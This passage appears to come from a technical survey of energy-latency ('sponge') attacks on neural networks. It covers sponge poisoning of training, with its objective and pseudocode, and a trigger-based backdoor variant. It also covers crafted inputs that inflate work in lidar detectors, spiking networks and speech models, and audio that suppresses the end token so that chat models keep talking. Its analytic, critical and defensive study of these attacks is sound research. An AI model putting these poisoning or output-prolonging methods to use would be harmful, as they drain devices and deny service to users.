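In some research software, the amount of computation does depend on the input. *CLAMP* (2025) proposes skipping multiplications adaptively while a network runs on an ultra-low-power microcontroller. *Leaky Nets* (2021), a paper on recovering secret models and inputs from a chip's timing and power, describes networks that skip a multiplication, and don't fetch its weight from memory, whenever either number is zero. The timing revealed which pixels were blank in images of handwritten digits. Any device whose timing reveals zeros in this way also takes longer when there are fewer of them,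 which is what an energy-latency attack needs. However, raw accelerometer readings are seldom exactly zero, because of gravity and noise, so a motion model's zeros would mostly be in its later layers.

Spiking networks, which pass on brief pulses and stay silent in between, are a clearer case. *SpikeDuet* (2026) compared two ways of running six of them on an ordinary microcontroller. Dense processing on the chip's accelerator took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as sparse code on its Cortex-M33 processor. Software that gains this much from silence could lose some of it when an input causes more pulses. (The next section covers an attack on spiking networks.)

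#### Small differences in timing

Running time can also vary on a microcontroller that skips no computation. *Leaky Nets* lists specifications for two processors, a Cortex-M0+ and an 8-bit Atmel chip. Neither has hardware for numbers with a decimal point, so both multiply them using software routines whose running time depends on the values. Developers often convert microcontroller models to 8-bit whole numbers, which avoids these routines.

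Activation functions can also make running time vary, because code that checks whether a number is negative may take a different path for each answer. In *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021) used this variation to attack networks on two microcontrollers. Their attacker makes small changes to the input, times the device and uses the timing differences to decide which changes to keep. The resulting inputs increased the number of nodes with a non-zero output and made the network give wrong labels.

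This comes close to an energy-latency attack, since the attacker raised the number of non-zero activations on a real microcontroller using only a timer. But Nakai and colleagues aimed to cause wrong labels, not to slow the device down. They traced the weakness to how the activation function was implemented and countered it with a version that takes the same time for every input. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) develops the same kind of protection.

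Activating more nodes probably adds very little delay. A hypothetical layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs performs 8,192 multiplications but only 64 activations. If a multiplication takes one clock cycle and an active node takes two cycles more than an inactive one, activating all 64 nodes adds 128 cycles, which is less than 2% of the time spent on multiplications.

### Sponge poisoning: training a model to leave fewer zeros

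The tests on phones and on motion data all used attacks on the training process. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues introduced this method in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. Their attacker controls some or all of the training and must keep the model accurate.

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $w$ to reduce a loss $L$, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Sponge poisoning subtracts a second term:

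$$\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x, y, w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x, w)$$

$D$ is the whole training set and $P$ the part of it that the attacker controls. $E$ is the smooth count of non-zero activations from the section on image classifiers, added up over all layers. Because of the minus sign, training increases this count while it reduces the errors, and $\lambda$ sets how much the count matters. The examples in $P$ keep their original content and labels. The attacker changes only what the training algorithm does with them:

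```
for each training example (x, y):
    step = direction that reduces L(x, y, w)
    if (x, y) is in P:
        step = step + lambda * (direction that increases E(x, w))
    w = w + learning_rate * step
```

The model can stay accurate because even a tiny activation counts as non-zero. Suppose a node computes −0.2 for most inputs, which ReLU turns into 0. If training raises the node's bias (a constant added to every sum) by 0.25, the output becomes 0.05. The next layer's results hardly change, but a chip that skips zeros now has to process that value.

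Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on small images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). They estimated energy with the chip simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built. The table shows their results for the stronger settings of $\lambda$, with the attacker controlling 15% of the updates. The energy columns give energy use as a share of what the chip would use if it skipped nothing, and the last energy column shows the factor that would result from removing every zero.

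| Images | Network | Energy, clean model | Energy, poisoned model | Amplification factor | Largest possible | Accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 74.9% | 92.2% | 1.23 | 1.34 | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 68.9% | 89.4% | 1.30 | 1.45 | 88.0% → 87.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 96.7% | 1.26 | 1.30 | 94.7% → 92.9% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 70.8% | 95.6% | 1.35 | 1.41 | 93.3% → 93.2% |
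| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 1.46 | 1.49 | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 62.7% | 98.4% | 1.57 | 1.59 | 77.1% → 79.7% |

The highest factor, 1.57, is almost the largest possible for that network. Across the six cases, poisoning removed between 66% and 96% of the saving from skipping zeros. The best images crafted for ResNet-18 in 2021 removed about a fifth of the saving, but the comparison is loose because those tests used larger photographs. A poisoner still has an obvious advantage because it can change the point at which each node becomes active.

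Controlling 15% of the training updates instead of 5% made little difference. The factor for VGG-16 on CelebA was 1.56 at 5%. A few poisoned updates affect every input because all inputs pass through the same parameters. Most of the extra activity came from ReLU and from max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

A limit on energy use may not protect the buyer either. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attacker can lower $\lambda$ until the model just meets the limit, and that the buyer can't easily tell how much energy a clean version would have used.

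According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues later trained image classifiers to use extra energy only when a picture contains a hidden trigger. An unusual movement might trigger an activity recogniser in the same way, but the attacker would again need access to its training.

### Poisoned models on two phones

The simulator counts operations on a hypothetical chip. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoned models on two real phones. One had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then Qualcomm's newest processor, and the other had a Snapdragon 845, which is several years older. The models, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, classified CIFAR-10 pictures, so the tests did not cover sensor data.

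The attacker poisoned a quarter of the training data. An app then classified pictures continuously for about 20 to 40 minutes on a phone in flight mode with its screen dimmed. The paper gives the length of a run as 100,000 pictures in one place and as 100 passes through 10,000 pictures (one million) in another.

On the newer phone, the clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery, and poisoned versions used 17%, 20% and 21% as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10 to 20. On the older phone, the clean model also used 16%, and the poisoned ones used 18%, 19% and 18%. Wang and colleagues found no firm effect on the older phone and conclude that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable.

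Their other measurements cast doubt on the increase for the newer phone as well. The app also recorded the battery's current and voltage. Multiplying the average power by the running time gives the energy for the main part of each run, after the phone had warmed up:

| Processor | Network | Battery level used, clean → poisoned | Average power (W) | Time (minutes) | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
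| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 16% → 21% | 6.3 → 7.1 | 37.2 → 33.9 | 14.1 → 14.4 |
| 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 16% → 20% | 7.0 → 6.9 | 27.0 → 27.1 | 11.3 → 11.2 |
| 845 | MobileNetV3 | 16% → 18% | 3.4 → 3.4 | 24.0 → 23.6 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| 845 | MobileNetV2 | 14% → 16% | 3.4 → 3.3 | 19.3 → 20.1 | 3.9 → 4.0 |

The MobileNetV3 rows are for the strongest attack, with $\lambda = 20$. (The paper labels its power figures as milliwatts, which would mean over 6 kilowatts for the newer phone. Current times voltage shows that they are microwatts.)

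On the newer phone, the poisoned MobileNetV3 used 31% more energy than the clean model, judged by battery level. The increase was 2% when calculated from power and time, because the poisoned model drew more power but finished 9% sooner. With $\lambda = 10$, it used 4% less energy than the clean model. The poisoned MobileNetV2 drew slightly less power than the clean one, although the battery level fell further.

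It's hard to say which measure is more accurate. The recorded current implies that the clean MobileNetV3 used about 23% of the newer phone's 4,600 mAh battery, but the phone showed a drop of only 16%. Each result also seems to come from a single run, and the phones report battery level in whole percentage points, so the increases of two points on the older phone could easily be noise. An increase of five points is less likely to be noise. Repeated runs with an external power meter could settle the question.

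The experiment also doesn't establish that either phone skipped zero activations. Wang and colleagues cite a Samsung chip as evidence that phones have hardware that can do this, but neither test phone used that chip. The cited efficiency gain also applies when 75% of a network's weights, not its activations, are zero.

The survey by Gu and colleagues lists another poisoning attack tested on dedicated hardware, called EvoWeight. It targets federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The attack raised the power consumption of honest participants' FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) without affecting the model's accuracy. Developers of wearables also use federated learning because it keeps personal readings on the device, so an attacker could plausibly poison an activity recogniser this way.

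### The first study of models that read motion sensors

Hasan and colleagues extended sponge poisoning from images to motion data and describe their work as the first systematic study of energy-latency attacks on sensing models. They used two sets of accelerometer and gyroscope recordings from phones, UCI HAR and MotionSense. For each dataset, they applied the sponge objective to none, 10% or all of the training data, with $\lambda = 1$, and tested the models on a fifth of the recordings.

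The paper calls the affected training data "sponge samples", but they aren't crafted inputs, because the attacker it considers can't access the device or its readings once the model is in use.

Hasan and colleagues report that energy use and running time rose as they poisoned more of the data. They show the increases in charts but don't state the amounts in the text. They conclude that wearable activity recognition is "highly susceptible" to such attacks.

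The test hardware makes that conclusion difficult to accept. All the measurements come from a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti SUPER, a graphics card rated at 285 watts, roughly a thousand times the power of a microcontroller. More seriously, ordinary GPU software doesn't skip individual zero activations, as Gu and colleagues point out. A poisoned model and a clean one with the same layers should therefore do almost the same amount of work on that card. If the poisoned one really used much more energy, something other than the loss of zeros would have to explain it.

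Measurement error is a likely explanation, because the workload was so small. UCI HAR contains 10,299 windows, and a fifth of them is about 2,060. If the computer classified those windows in a tenth of a second while drawing 300 watts, it would use 30 joules, or 0.000008 kilowatt-hours. Hasan and colleagues measured energy in kilowatt-hours with CodeCarbon, a tool that estimates the energy use of computer programs. Some readings were so small that they appear as zero on the charts. The researchers suspect that the energy use fell below the tool's precision and plan to repeat the work with other hardware and software.

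The accuracy results also differ from those of Cinà and colleagues, whose poisoned models lost less than two percentage points in the tests above. On both motion datasets, accuracy dropped significantly when Hasan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, then recovered as they poisoned more. They suggest that the extra term acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. That might explain the recovery but not the drop. In practice, 10% is closer to what an attacker might control in federated learning, and an owner would probably not install a model that had become noticeably less accurate.

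Counting non-zero activations would have avoided the problems with the hardware and the measuring tool, because the count shows directly whether the poisoning worked and is the same on a desktop as on a watch. The paper evaluates only accuracy, energy and running time. It shows that a small motion model trained with the sponge objective, with all the data poisoned, can still be a working classifier. It does not test whether such a model would drain a watch's battery faster.

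Converting a model to 8-bit numbers might also undo some of the poisoning. Suppose that a layer's activations range from 0 to 6 and the conversion divides this range into 255 steps of about 0.024. An activation of 0.01 is less than half a step, so it rounds to zero. Yet with the setting that Hasan and colleagues used, $\sigma = 0.00001$, the attacker's smooth count treats that activation as almost fully non-zero:

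$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.00001} \approx 0.91$$

Training could therefore satisfy the attacker's objective with activations that disappear when the developer prepares the model for a microcontroller. An attacker who expected this could choose a larger $\sigma$, which rewards larger activations, but these might reduce accuracy more.

### Pruning a poisoned model

Hasan and colleagues also tested pruning as a defence. Pruning removes less important parts of a trained network, and developers already use it to fit many models on small devices. One advantage is that owners can prune a model after receiving it from an untrusted trainer. The researchers tried weight pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, and neuron pruning, which removes whole nodes and their connections. They removed between 10% and 50% of the weights or nodes.

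They report that removing 10% of the neurons significantly reduced energy use and running time while accuracy stayed about the same. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, especially when they removed neurons. Overall, pruning weights was better than pruning neurons at reducing running time and preserving accuracy. The text gives no figures for how much pruning reduced the overhead, so it can't confirm the factors that Gu and colleagues attribute to this study in their survey.

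These measurements have the same weaknesses as the measurements of the attack. Hasan and colleagues describe the differences in energy as marginal and note that even the clean, unpruned model gave slightly different readings from run to run. The advantage of weight pruning is particularly hard to explain. A GPU normally multiplies by zero the same way it multiplies by any other number, so setting weights to zero shouldn't save time unless special software takes advantage of the zeros.

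On a chip that does skip zeros, pruning would save energy, but it might not reduce the attack's amplification factor. Suppose that the chip skips a multiplication when either the weight or the activation is zero, and that the two kinds of zero occur independently. It then performs a share $a \times w$ of the multiplications, where $a$ is the share of activations that are non-zero and $w$ the share of weights that are. The factor by which poisoning increases the number of multiplications is

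$$\frac{a_{\text{poisoned}} \times w}{a_{\text{clean}} \times w} = \frac{a_{\text{poisoned}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

and $w$ cancels out. If poisoning raises $a$ from 0.6 to 0.9, the chip performs 90% of the multiplications instead of 60%. With half of the weights gone, it performs 45% instead of 30%. The factor is 1.5 in both cases.

The owner still benefits from pruning, because the pruned, poisoned model does less work than the unpruned clean model. Neuron pruning could also reduce the factor if it removed the nodes the attacker activated, but a method that keeps the most active nodes would tend to leave those in place.

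Pruning may also fail when the attacker changes only the model's biases, as te Lintelo and colleagues do in their SkipSponge attack. Gu and colleagues report that SkipSponge increased energy use by 1.4 to 13.1% with less than 1% of the training data. They also report that it still worked after fine-pruning, a defence that combines pruning with further training, unless the defender adapted the method to target the altered biases.

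Cinà and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by reversing the sign of the energy term and training further, so that the models produced more zero activations. For VGG-16 on CelebA, this reduced energy from 98.4% of the level without zero-skipping to 55.5%, below the original clean model's 62.7%, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. On the traffic signs, VGG-16's energy fell only from 95.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy fell by almost three points. A good repair took about as much computation as training a new model, so it is of little use to an owner who outsourced training because it was too expensive. This matters less for an activity recogniser, which is small enough to train from scratch on a desktop computer.

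### No published test of crafted readings

All these experiments changed the model. No published study appears to have crafted accelerometer or gyroscope readings to make an activity recogniser trained without tampering use more time or energy. The same seems to be true of models that read radar, Wi-Fi signals or medical sensors such as heart monitors. The closest test on sensor data is in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which attacked spiking networks that process event-camera and artificial-cochlea recordings.

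Research on the security of small devices has mostly looked at threats other than energy-latency attacks. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted about 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers between 2015 and 2023, and only nine on its security. The survey rates the severity of 11 kinds of attack, none of which is an energy-latency attack. It includes adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a model, but rates them as a danger to the correctness of the answers, with no effect on availability.

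In research on Wi-Fi sensing, "availability" has a different meaning. These systems detect people and their movements from the way bodies disturb radio signals. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) describes attackers who transmit signals that distort the measurements, which can make the system unusable. Such an attack gives the model bad data but doesn't cause extra computation.

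Good evidence shows that attackers can craft motion readings that cause wrong labels. *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* tested whether readings crafted to fool one activity recogniser also fool another. They usually did when any wrong label would do, but when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, success ranged from 0% to 80%. Transfer fell sharply as the two systems' data became less alike, and the sensor's position on the body also mattered. The same search methods could be used to look for readings that produce fewer zero activations or keep confidence too low for an early exit, but success at changing labels is weak evidence of how much extra computation an attacker could cause.

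A developer can find the limit for a particular device without such a search. For a two-stage design or a network with early exits, the developer can run every stage on every window and compare the energy used with that for a normal day's recordings. For a device that skips zeros, the developer can feed each layer artificial activations that contain no zeros. If the software uses dense routines and the model has only one path, both tests should give a factor close to 1, and no pattern of movement can increase the work per window by much.

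## Lidar, speech and event-based sensors: attacks tested at inference time

Crafted motion readings remain untested, but researchers have crafted inputs that raise the workload of models for three other kinds of sensor. Each attack uses a mechanism from the earlier sections:

| Data | What the attack increases | How the altered input reached the model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
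| Lidar scans | Candidate boxes | Digitally | Time on desktop processors |
| Lidar data shared between cars | Candidate boxes | Digitally, in place of another car's message | Time on a test car's computer, desktop GPUs and a Jetson |
| Speech for transcription | Output tokens | Digitally | Tokens and time |
| Speech to a chat model | Output tokens | Digitally | Tokens and memory |
| Event-camera and artificial-cochlea recordings | Spikes, the network's non-zero activations | Digitally | Operations, converted into estimated energy |

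None of these experiments sent the altered signal through a physical sensor, and none measured the drain on a battery.

### Lidar: candidate boxes in three dimensions

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness, and a full scan gives a "cloud" of many thousands of points. *SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies how to slow down the detectors that find cars and people in such clouds.

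These detectors first group the points, then run a neural network, then remove duplicate boxes with NMS. Grouping time grows in proportion to the number of points, so an attacker would have to add a great many to slow it noticeably. The network does a fixed amount of work, which leaves NMS as the main target. Its workload depends on the number of candidate boxes, as it does in camera-based detectors.

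#### Getting past the grouping step

The detectors that Liu and colleagues attacked group points in one of two ways. Bird's-eye-view detectors divide the space into small cubes and mark each cube 1 if it contains a point and 0 if it is empty. Voxel detectors also use a grid, but they keep the coordinates of the points in each cell, up to a limit, and drop the empty cells.

To craft an attack, the researchers needed to calculate how moving a point slightly affects the boxes. In a voxel detector, the coordinates go straight into the network, so the researchers only had to rewrite the grouping software to allow this calculation. In a bird's-eye-view detector, moving a point within its cube changes nothing, and moving it across the edge changes the cube's value abruptly from 1 to 0.

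They therefore used a smooth stand-in while crafting the attack. Along one axis, for a point at distance $r$ from the centre of a cube of width $X$, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{1 - \text{sign}(r - X/2)}{2}, \qquad \text{sign}(z) \approx \tanh(k \cdot \text{arctanh}(z))$$

The exact sign function gives 1 inside the cube and 0 outside. The approximation replaces that step with a slope that gets steeper as $k$ increases. With $X = 1$ and $k = 10$, a point 0.4 from the centre along one axis scores 0.88, and one just outside, at 0.6, scores 0.12. Moving the second point inwards raises its score gradually, so the optimiser has a gradient to follow. The full formula multiplies the scores for the three axes.

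The attack's objective resembles that of Phantom Sponges but also favours boxes that are far apart. Another term keeps the altered points close to the original ones. One version moves existing points, and the other adds new ones, up to 3% of the original number.

#### Slowdowns on six detectors

The tests used KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car in real traffic. The table shows results on an RTX 3090 Ti GPU, as multiples of the usual value. (The paper gives increases, so its figures are lower by 1.)

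| Detector | Grouping | Boxes, moved points | NMS time, moved points | Total time, moved points | Total time, added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | Bird's-eye view | 36 | 117 | 86 | 49 |
| YOLO3D | Bird's-eye view | 500 | 3,138 | 328 | 96 |
| Complex-YOLO | Bird's-eye view | 540 | 446 | 138 | 37 |
| VoxelNet | Voxel | 49 | 15 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| PointPillars | Voxel | 167 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
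| SECOND | Voxel | 129 | 33 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The bird's-eye-view detectors slowed down far more, but this is probably due more to their software than to the type of detector. Their NMS ran in Python, while VoxelNet and PointPillars used faster C++ code and SECOND used GPU acceleration. PIXOR's NMS took 117 times as long for 36 times as many boxes, whereas PointPillars' took about 10 times as long for 167 times as many. A production car would probably use fast code, so total slowdowns of 3 to 5 times are a better guide than factors in the hundreds.

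Some of the baselines are also very small. Weaker attacks changed the number of boxes YOLO3D produced by multiples of 50%, which suggests that it produced only about two for an ordinary scan.

An attack can slow a model by a larger factor on a faster processor. PIXOR took 86 times as long under attack on the GPU, but only 5.9 times as long on the CPU. The GPU runs the network much faster, so NMS normally takes up a larger share of the total running time. The published increases imply that this share was about 73% on the GPU and 3% on the CPU. The paper's latency table gives no times in milliseconds, so we can't tell from these factors how late a detection would be.

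The attacker also has to know the detector. In tests on PIXOR, VoxelNet and PointPillars, clouds with moved points produced 36 to 167 times as many boxes on the detector they were made for, but only 2 to 4 times as many on the others. Clouds made for all three detectors at once produced 7 to 9 times as many.

#### Whether a laser could deliver the points

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the data after it leaves the sensor, but they also simulated two physical constraints. Random errors of about a centimetre reduced the number of boxes by less than 3% on VoxelNet and PointPillars and by less than 13% on PIXOR. Keeping the points on the fixed grid of directions in which a lidar fires weakened the attack more. The factor by which the attack multiplied the number of boxes fell from 167 to 91 on PointPillars and from 36 to 14 on PIXOR.

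According to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar, earlier work showed that roadside lasers can add thousands of false points per scan to real lidar sensors without any knowledge of the detector. These attacks create false objects or hide real ones. A 3% addition to a scan of 120,000 points would be 3,600 points, so the number of points, at least, might be feasible.

Placing the points is harder. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes a method that stays within the sensor's limits by allowing at most one point per laser ray. SlowLiDAR would need precisely placed points spread widely enough to create many separate boxes, and its experiments didn't test whether a laser can place them that way.

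### Cars that share lidar data

Cars can see past obstacles by exchanging sensor data over radio. To save bandwidth, each car's network first condenses its scan into a feature map, a bird's-eye grid of numbers. The receiving car merges the maps and looks for objects in the result. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) slowed this process by altering the map that one car sends. The attacker therefore avoids the difficult grouping step and doesn't have to interfere with the victim's own sensor.

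The altered map makes the receiving car produce more candidate boxes, so this is another attack on NMS. The attack's objective penalises boxes that are too large or at implausible heights, since the software would discard those early. The attacker has the victim's map only from the previous moment, so the attack predicts the current map by shifting the old one according to the cars' reported movements. Against a system called Where2comm, the attack increased running time to 49 times the usual with this prediction and 1.7 times without it.

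The table shows average times for four systems. The researchers counted an attack as successful when processing took more than 1.5 seconds.

| System | RTX 2080 Super, usual → attacked (s) | Over 1.5 s | RTX 4090, usual → attacked (s) | Over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 → 2.98 | 99.6% | 0.018 → 1.29 | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.050 → 4.08 | 100% | 0.021 → 1.73 | 99.8% |
| Where2comm | 0.051 → 2.25 | 96.9% | 0.026 → 1.04 | 0.6% |
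| V2VAM | 0.042 → 1.01 | 15.3% | 0.023 → 0.48 | 0% |

The paper's summary reports a slowdown of over 90 times, delays of over 3 seconds and a 100% success rate, but only CoAlign on the older GPU meets all three. The figure of 90 is the average of the slowdowns for individual frames. Dividing the average time under attack by the average normal time gives a slowdown of about 82 times.

The older GPU was in the computer of a real test vehicle, which is why Gu and colleagues list the result as a vehicle test. However, Wang and colleagues fed that computer recordings from a driving simulator, with no live lidar scans or radio messages. They also ran the attack on a Jetson Orin, where an ordinary frame already took about 0.3 seconds, and the relative increase was similar.

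Slow software seems to account for much of the delay here too. By default, at most 1,000 boxes enter NMS, which makes 499,500 pairs. CoAlign's extra 4 seconds is therefore at least 8 microseconds per pair, about 50,000 times as long as the camera detector needed on an RTX 3090. Comparing rotated boxes takes more arithmetic, but hardly 50,000 times as much. The research code may be comparing one pair at a time on the CPU, in which case faster code could remove most of the delay.

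It is also unclear whether the attacker could craft maps fast enough for live traffic. The attack takes ten optimisation steps, and the paper gives 50 milliseconds per iteration. If each step is one iteration, a map takes half a second to craft, and a typical lidar completes about five scans in that time.

ROBOSAC, a defence against false data, looks for dishonest cars by repeating the detection with different groups of cars. It restored accuracy but made the delay worse. On the RTX 4090, AttFusion's time under attack rose from about 82 times the usual to 779 times.

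### Speech recognition: a longer transcript from the same recording

Many speech recognisers use the same encoder-decoder design as the translation models described earlier, so making the end-of-sequence token less probable lengthens a transcript just as it lengthens a translation. A waveform is also easier to adjust than text, because an attacker can slightly change each of its many sample values.

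Recognisers that use a method called CTC don't have this weakness, because they produce a fixed number of tokens for a given recording and then delete the surplus ones.

Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, attacked three public models with decoders. Their attacker knows the model's parameters and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the waveform that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i^{\text{eos}} - q_n\right)$$

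The first term keeps the change small. In the brackets, $\ell_i^{\text{eos}}$ measures how likely the transcript is to end at step $i$, and $q_n$ is the probability of the second most likely token at the last step. Raising $q_n$ helps another token displace the ending. (The paper prints a plus sign before $q_n$, but its explanation requires a minus.)

The table shows averages for two of the models on three collections of recorded speech:

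| Model | Recordings | Tokens, usual → attacked | Time, usual → attacked (ms) | Factor for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | LibriSpeech | 22 → 1,001 | 218 → 8,722 | 40 |
| Speech2Text | OpenSLR | 91 → 1,001 | 932 → 8,767 | 9.4 |
| Speech2Text | VCTK | 22 → 1,001 | 242 → 10,091 | 42 |
| Whisper | LibriSpeech | 23 → 43 | 376 → 637 | 1.7 |
| Whisper | OpenSLR | 22 → 37 | 376 → 600 | 1.6 |
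| Whisper | VCTK | 18 → 32 | 308 → 499 | 1.6 |

The headline factor of 40 comes from Speech2Text, whose attacked transcripts all ran to the output limit of 1,001 tokens. On OpenSLR, attacked transcripts took about as long as those for LibriSpeech, but the factor was only 9.4 because at least one unaltered recording had already reached the limit, which raised the average for unaltered recordings. The output limit and the usual transcript length therefore determine the largest possible factor, as they do for text models.

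Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, was much harder to slow down, and the paper doesn't explain why. One attacked recording made it write 441 tokens, but the average transcript was less than twice its usual length.

The third model, Speech2Text2, took about 18 times as long under attack. Its timings are hard to interpret, because it took 10.7 seconds on LibriSpeech under two versions of the attack, although it produced an average of 153 tokens under one and 430 under the other.

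Random noise of a similar size had little effect in most of the tests, so the slowdown depends on the exact shape of the change. Haque and colleagues added that change directly to the audio data, so they did not test the distortion that a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone would introduce. The paper mentions battery drain as a possible harm but reports only token counts and running time.

#### Chat models that listen and speak

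Some newer models take speech as input and answer in speech without first writing a transcript. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, prolonged these models' answers with a more elaborate version of the same attack. Its objective gives more weight to the end-of-sequence token at later steps, where an ending is more likely. Without this part of the objective, one model's answers averaged 289 tokens, compared with 950 for the full attack.

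With output limited to 1,024 tokens, the average answer grew from 198 to 942 tokens on LFM2.5-Audio, from 214 to 920 on Fun-Audio-Chat and from 187 to 913 on Qwen2-Audio. These increases, by factors of 4.3 to 4.9, are close to the largest the limit allows. Most of the extra output was silence between stretches of speech, and the words changed little. The researchers measured answer length and memory use but not time or energy.

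This attack would be difficult to deliver through a microphone because it changes each sample of the waveform by at most 0.0001. If the waveform has the usual range of −1 to 1, that is about three of the smallest steps in 16-bit audio. MP3 compression can also significantly weaken the attack. Inputs made for one model caused another to reach the limit in only 7 to 13% of cases.

Spoken requests may be a more practical way to attack speech models. As a comparison, Cheng and colleagues adapted two attacks designed for text models to speech. They describe the results as limited, but the answers were 2.5 to 3.6 times their usual length. A request that works through its words doesn't depend on tiny details of the waveform, so it should be more likely to work when played through a loudspeaker, although people nearby would hear it.

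### Spiking networks: more events, more operations

Each pixel in an event camera outputs an event only when its brightness changes, so the camera doesn't take full pictures. An artificial cochlea does something similar for sound, with a separate channel for each band of frequencies. Spiking neural networks suit such data because their neurons also communicate through brief, identical pulses, called spikes.

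A spiking neuron keeps a running total, called its membrane potential, which rises when spikes arrive and leaks away in between. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike to every neuron it connects to. If each incoming spike adds 0.4, a tenth of the total leaks away per time step, and the threshold is 1, then spikes at steps 1 and 3 bring the total to 0.72 and the neuron does not fire. With an extra spike at step 2, the total reaches 1.08 at step 3 and the neuron fires. If it connects to 100 others, that one extra input spike causes 100 further operations.

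Chips for spiking neural networks do little work where there are no spikes. The usual measure of this work is the number of synaptic operations, one for each connection that a spike travels along. Running time can also depend on spikes. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, Sarada Krithivasan's team found that running time depends mainly on memory accesses to fetch connection weights and membrane potentials.

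This is the same zero-skipping mechanism as in image classifiers, but an attack has much more room to increase activity. If neurons fire in 5% of time steps, activity could in theory rise 20-fold, at which point every neuron would fire in every step. For ResNet-18, energy could rise by at most about 15%.

Krithivasan's team attacked spiking networks that classify ordinary photographs converted into spikes. Gu and colleagues report that spikes increased by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 and energy by 1.4 to 2.2. In July 2026, Raptis and Stratigopoulos extended this work to event data in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*. They attacked three networks, one each for recognising handwritten digits recorded by an event camera (NMNIST), spoken digits from a software model of the cochlea (SHD) and hand gestures recorded by an event camera (IBM DVS Gesture).

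#### Inputs crafted one by one

An event recording consists of zeros and ones, so an attacker can't change it by small amounts. Raptis and Stratigopoulos gave each position in the recording an adjustable score that determined whether to flip its value. They rounded the results to zeros and ones when running the network but ignored the rounding when calculating how to adjust the scores.

Their objective pushes every neuron to fire at every time step. A second term increases the spikes for the class that the network originally chose, which helps preserve its answer, and a third limits the number of flips. These are the results on the full test sets, with the mean crafting times on an Nvidia A100:

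| Data | Factor for operations | Predictions kept | Accuracy | Positions flipped | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 1.50 | 99.5% | 98.2% → 97.7% | 5,494 (0.8%) | 4.6 s |
| SHD | 1.61 | 99.9% | 76.2% → 76.1% | 2,167 (1.2%) | 1.1 s |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 2.60 | 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% | 54,569 (0.1%) | 241 s |

Unlike most of the attacks on image classifiers, these raised the workload substantially with almost no loss of accuracy. They flipped only a small percentage of positions, but nearly all positions in an event recording are empty, so the flips could still be numerous compared with the real events. A monitor that counts events might notice them.

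The attack on the gesture recogniser cannot be run live, because crafting the input took about four minutes for each 1.45-second gesture. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore treat these results as an upper bound on what crafted inputs can do.

#### One mask for every input

They also made a universal perturbation for each network, a fixed mask that flips the same positions in every recording. To choose the positions, they averaged the effect of each flip across 100 to 200 training recordings, which took about a minute. Applying the finished mask takes almost no computation.

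| Data | Factor for operations | Predictions kept | Accuracy | Positions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 1.19 | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% | 2,936 |
| SHD | 1.24 | 73% | 76.2% → 65.8% | 304 |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 1.09 | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% | 30,465 |

The masks are much weaker and change many more answers. An operator who checks accuracy might notice the drop of 6 to 10 percentage points before the 9 to 24% increase in operations.

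#### Estimated energy and physical delivery

The energy figures are estimates for Loihi 1, Intel's research chip for spiking networks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of operations by a published figure of 23.6 picojoules per operation. On average, processing an unmodified gesture takes 8.98 millijoules, an individually crafted one 22.22 and a masked one 9.79. At one gesture per second, the mask would add about 70 joules a day.

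These estimates leave out static power and the energy for updating membrane potentials. If together these normally used as much energy as the synaptic operations and didn't grow under attack, multiplying the operations by 2.6 would multiply total energy by 1.8. The researchers leave measurements on an actual chip to future work.

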